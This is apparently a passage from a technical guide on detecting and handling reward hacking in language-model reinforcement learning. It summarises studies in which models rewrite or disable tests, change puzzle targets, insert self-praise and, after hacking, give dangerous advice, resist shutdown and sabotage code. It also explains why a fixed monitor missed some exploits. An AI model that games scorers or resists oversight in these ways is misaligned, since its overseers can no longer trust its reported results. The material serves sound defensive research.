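Detectors are hard to evaluate on an ordinary training run because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solves this with CHERRL, an environment with planted exploits. One judge scored each answer normally. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a planted feature, such as praise of itself, a warm closing phrase or the word "empower". The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see how much of the reward came from the bonus.

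They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had both crossed their thresholds. The step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result. The onset was sharp in some runs and gradual in others. For one formatting exploit, the 12 results ranged from step 301 to 443.

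Wang and colleagues compared detectors on the six runs with hacking that eight settings produced. They gave the detectors only the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, which a designer would have, and withheld the separate bonus.

| Detector | Runs detected | Total distance from the reference onset |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, an agent built for this task | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| General coding agent with the same language model | 6 of 6 | 198 steps |
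| General coding agents with three Claude models | 6 of 6 | 269 to 420 steps |
| Fixed monitor that reads single answers | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |
| The same monitor with access to the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over three runs |

RHDA can read any checkpoint, compute statistics and test its hypotheses with short programs. Most of its error came from the gradual formatting run. In the other five runs, its average error was about eight steps. One analysis cost about five cents.

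The fixed monitor read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed all three runs on health questions. The planted features in those runs were friendly closings, such as "feel free to ask", and remarks on how well the answer met the user's needs. A single medical answer that ends this way looks normal. The ending is suspicious only when nearly every late answer has it and few early ones do.

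RHDA analysed each run after training ended, so these results don't show that it would give a warning in time. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often a detector would raise a false alarm. RHDA sometimes named the wrong exploit, for example by mistaking one planted phrase for growing length, so a person should check its explanation before changing the scorer.

People can use the same search strategy without the agent. They compare answers from the beginning and end of training and note which features changed. Then they count one of those features at a few checkpoints, find where it rises fastest, and read more answers from that part of the run. To make a good case that it is an exploit, they show that the feature was rare before the rise, common afterwards and still rewarded. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough to date the onset. A trial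 version of the agent did that and placed an onset at step 631 when the reference was 116.

### Which methods carry over to fixed rules

Trip wires need no adaptation, since Guo and colleagues designed them for training that included code checks. The search across checkpoints should be easier with fixed rules than with a judge, because a designer can rerun the code on every saved output and plot each rule's contribution. With a judge, the designer has to infer hidden preferences from the scores.

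The exploitation rate can also be used for rule-based scoring functions when the rules are faulty. For a maths checker, the designer would take the answers that have started to pass since the last checkpoint and count how many a stricter checker rejects. The rate would miss an incomplete rule, because even a perfect panel would agree with the checker that "config" meets the word limit, and the rate would be zero. To catch this, people would have to judge whether the newly passing answers fulfil the request.

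The log-likelihood diagnostic is the least certain to transfer to rule-based scoring functions. A prompt with constraints already contains the rules, so the diagnostic has nothing to add to it. With VADER, a model shown the scoring rules might respond with "great great great", and a shrinking gap would then mean that the exploit was spreading. Adding a description of sincere praise to the prompt might work better, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested the method only with rubrics that the model could follow well. Throughout training, the panel gave high scores to the answers that the model wrote with the rubric in its prompt.

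Before a large run with any scorer, a designer can test the monitoring by planting an exploit. The designer adds a bonus for a harmless word, such as "umbrella", to a copy of the reward, trains a small model on it, and checks whether the monitoring catches the change. If the people reading the outputs don't notice that every one mentions umbrellas, they will probably miss subtler exploits too.

### Whether a learned exploit spreads

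A model that has learned to exploit one scorer may also exploit others. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with a number game in which the model has to reach a target using each given number once. For example, it can use 3, 5 and 7 to reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can change both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could count hacks exactly, as cases where the test passes but the original puzzle remains unsolved.

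In the experiment mentioned earlier, a few bad examples prepared several models to hack. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept only the examples that passed the test, which removed honest failures but kept successful hacks. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the filtered examples before reinforcement learning, it ended up hacking on 96% of the puzzles.

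The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always disabled the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack from the reward alone changed the target instead. So a trip wire for one exploit would have missed the other, even though the task and reward were the same.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems, including HumanEval, a set of Python tasks. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, while other tests stayed hidden. A small language model flagged programs that copied expected values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The hacking carried over to HumanEval, although the models hadn't trained on it. HumanEval is fairly similar to the training task, since both involve code and visible tests, and the flags depend on a small model's judgement. Still,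 the result shows that a model can keep using an exploit after the scorer that rewarded it is gone.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) looked for wider effects by fine-tuning models on short, harmless tasks in which the answer games a stated scoring method. The models then gamed other scorers and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also began to give dangerous advice and resist being switched off, although neither behavior appeared in the training examples.

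In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about possible hacks and then trained it in real coding environments at Anthropic. The model learned to hack, and it also started to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code. Standard safety training restored good behaviour in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to hack. Wong's group tested for a different benefit, whether the hacking itself would disappear.

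Both studies made the exploits unusually easy to learn. Taylor and colleagues supplied finished examples instead of letting the models discover exploits through a reward, while MacDiarmid and colleagues described the hacks in advance. Neither result implies that a model that learns to overuse positive words in restaurant reviews will go on to commit sabotage. Disabling a test is plainly cheating, whereas a writer might repeat "great" without meaning to deceive, and this difference could well affect what else a model learns. The findings do justify testing a model on other tasks after it has learned an exploit, especially one that tampers with the scorer.

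### Keep, retrain or discard

Before deciding what to do with a trained model, the designer should sample at least 300 new outputs with the settings users will have, because settings can change how often the model hacks. Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the number puzzles when it always chose the most likely token, but 85.0% when it sampled at random.

The quality test should be close to the trained task, because a more general test can favor the model that learned the exploit. In CHERRL, the model that had learned to praise itself on an instruction-following dataset scored 23.7 on IFBench, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model did slightly better, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for some of the habits the model had learned.

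| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Exploits are no more common than before training, and people rate the outputs higher | Keep the model |
| The exploit is cosmetic, such as odd spacing, and the outputs are otherwise better | Keep the model and clean up its outputs |
| The exploit lowers quality, but an earlier checkpoint is free of it and better than the starting model | Repair the scorer and retrain from that checkpoint |
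| No checkpoint is both free of the exploit and better than the starting model | Discard the run and start again with a repaired scorer |
| The model also games other scorers or tampers with tests elsewhere | Discard the model, and test earlier checkpoints on those tasks before using them |

A restart should use a checkpoint from well before the measured onset, because by the definition used in CHERRL, 15% to 30% of the top-scoring answers already had the planted feature at onset. If readers find the exploit in 5% of outputs at step 250, in 1% at step 200 and at its original rate at step 150, step 150 is the safer choice. A clean sample of 300 can't rule out a rarer exploit, so the designer should also run the trip wires and a program that searches for the known exploit in a much larger sample.

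Retraining from a late checkpoint with a repaired rule saves computing time, and the exploit should become rarer because it no longer earns reward. But the model may have lost skills while learning the exploit. In the Countdown-Code experiments, some models stopped producing correct solutions as they learned to hack. An earlier checkpoint is the better starting point unless the retrained model has regained those skills and passes the tests on other tasks.

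A discarded model can still do harm if someone trains another model on its outputs. Filtering those outputs with the scorer that the model learned to exploit doesn't help, because the exploits pass it. Anyone who wants to reuse the outputs has to check them another way, such as by solving the original puzzle again or having people read the texts.
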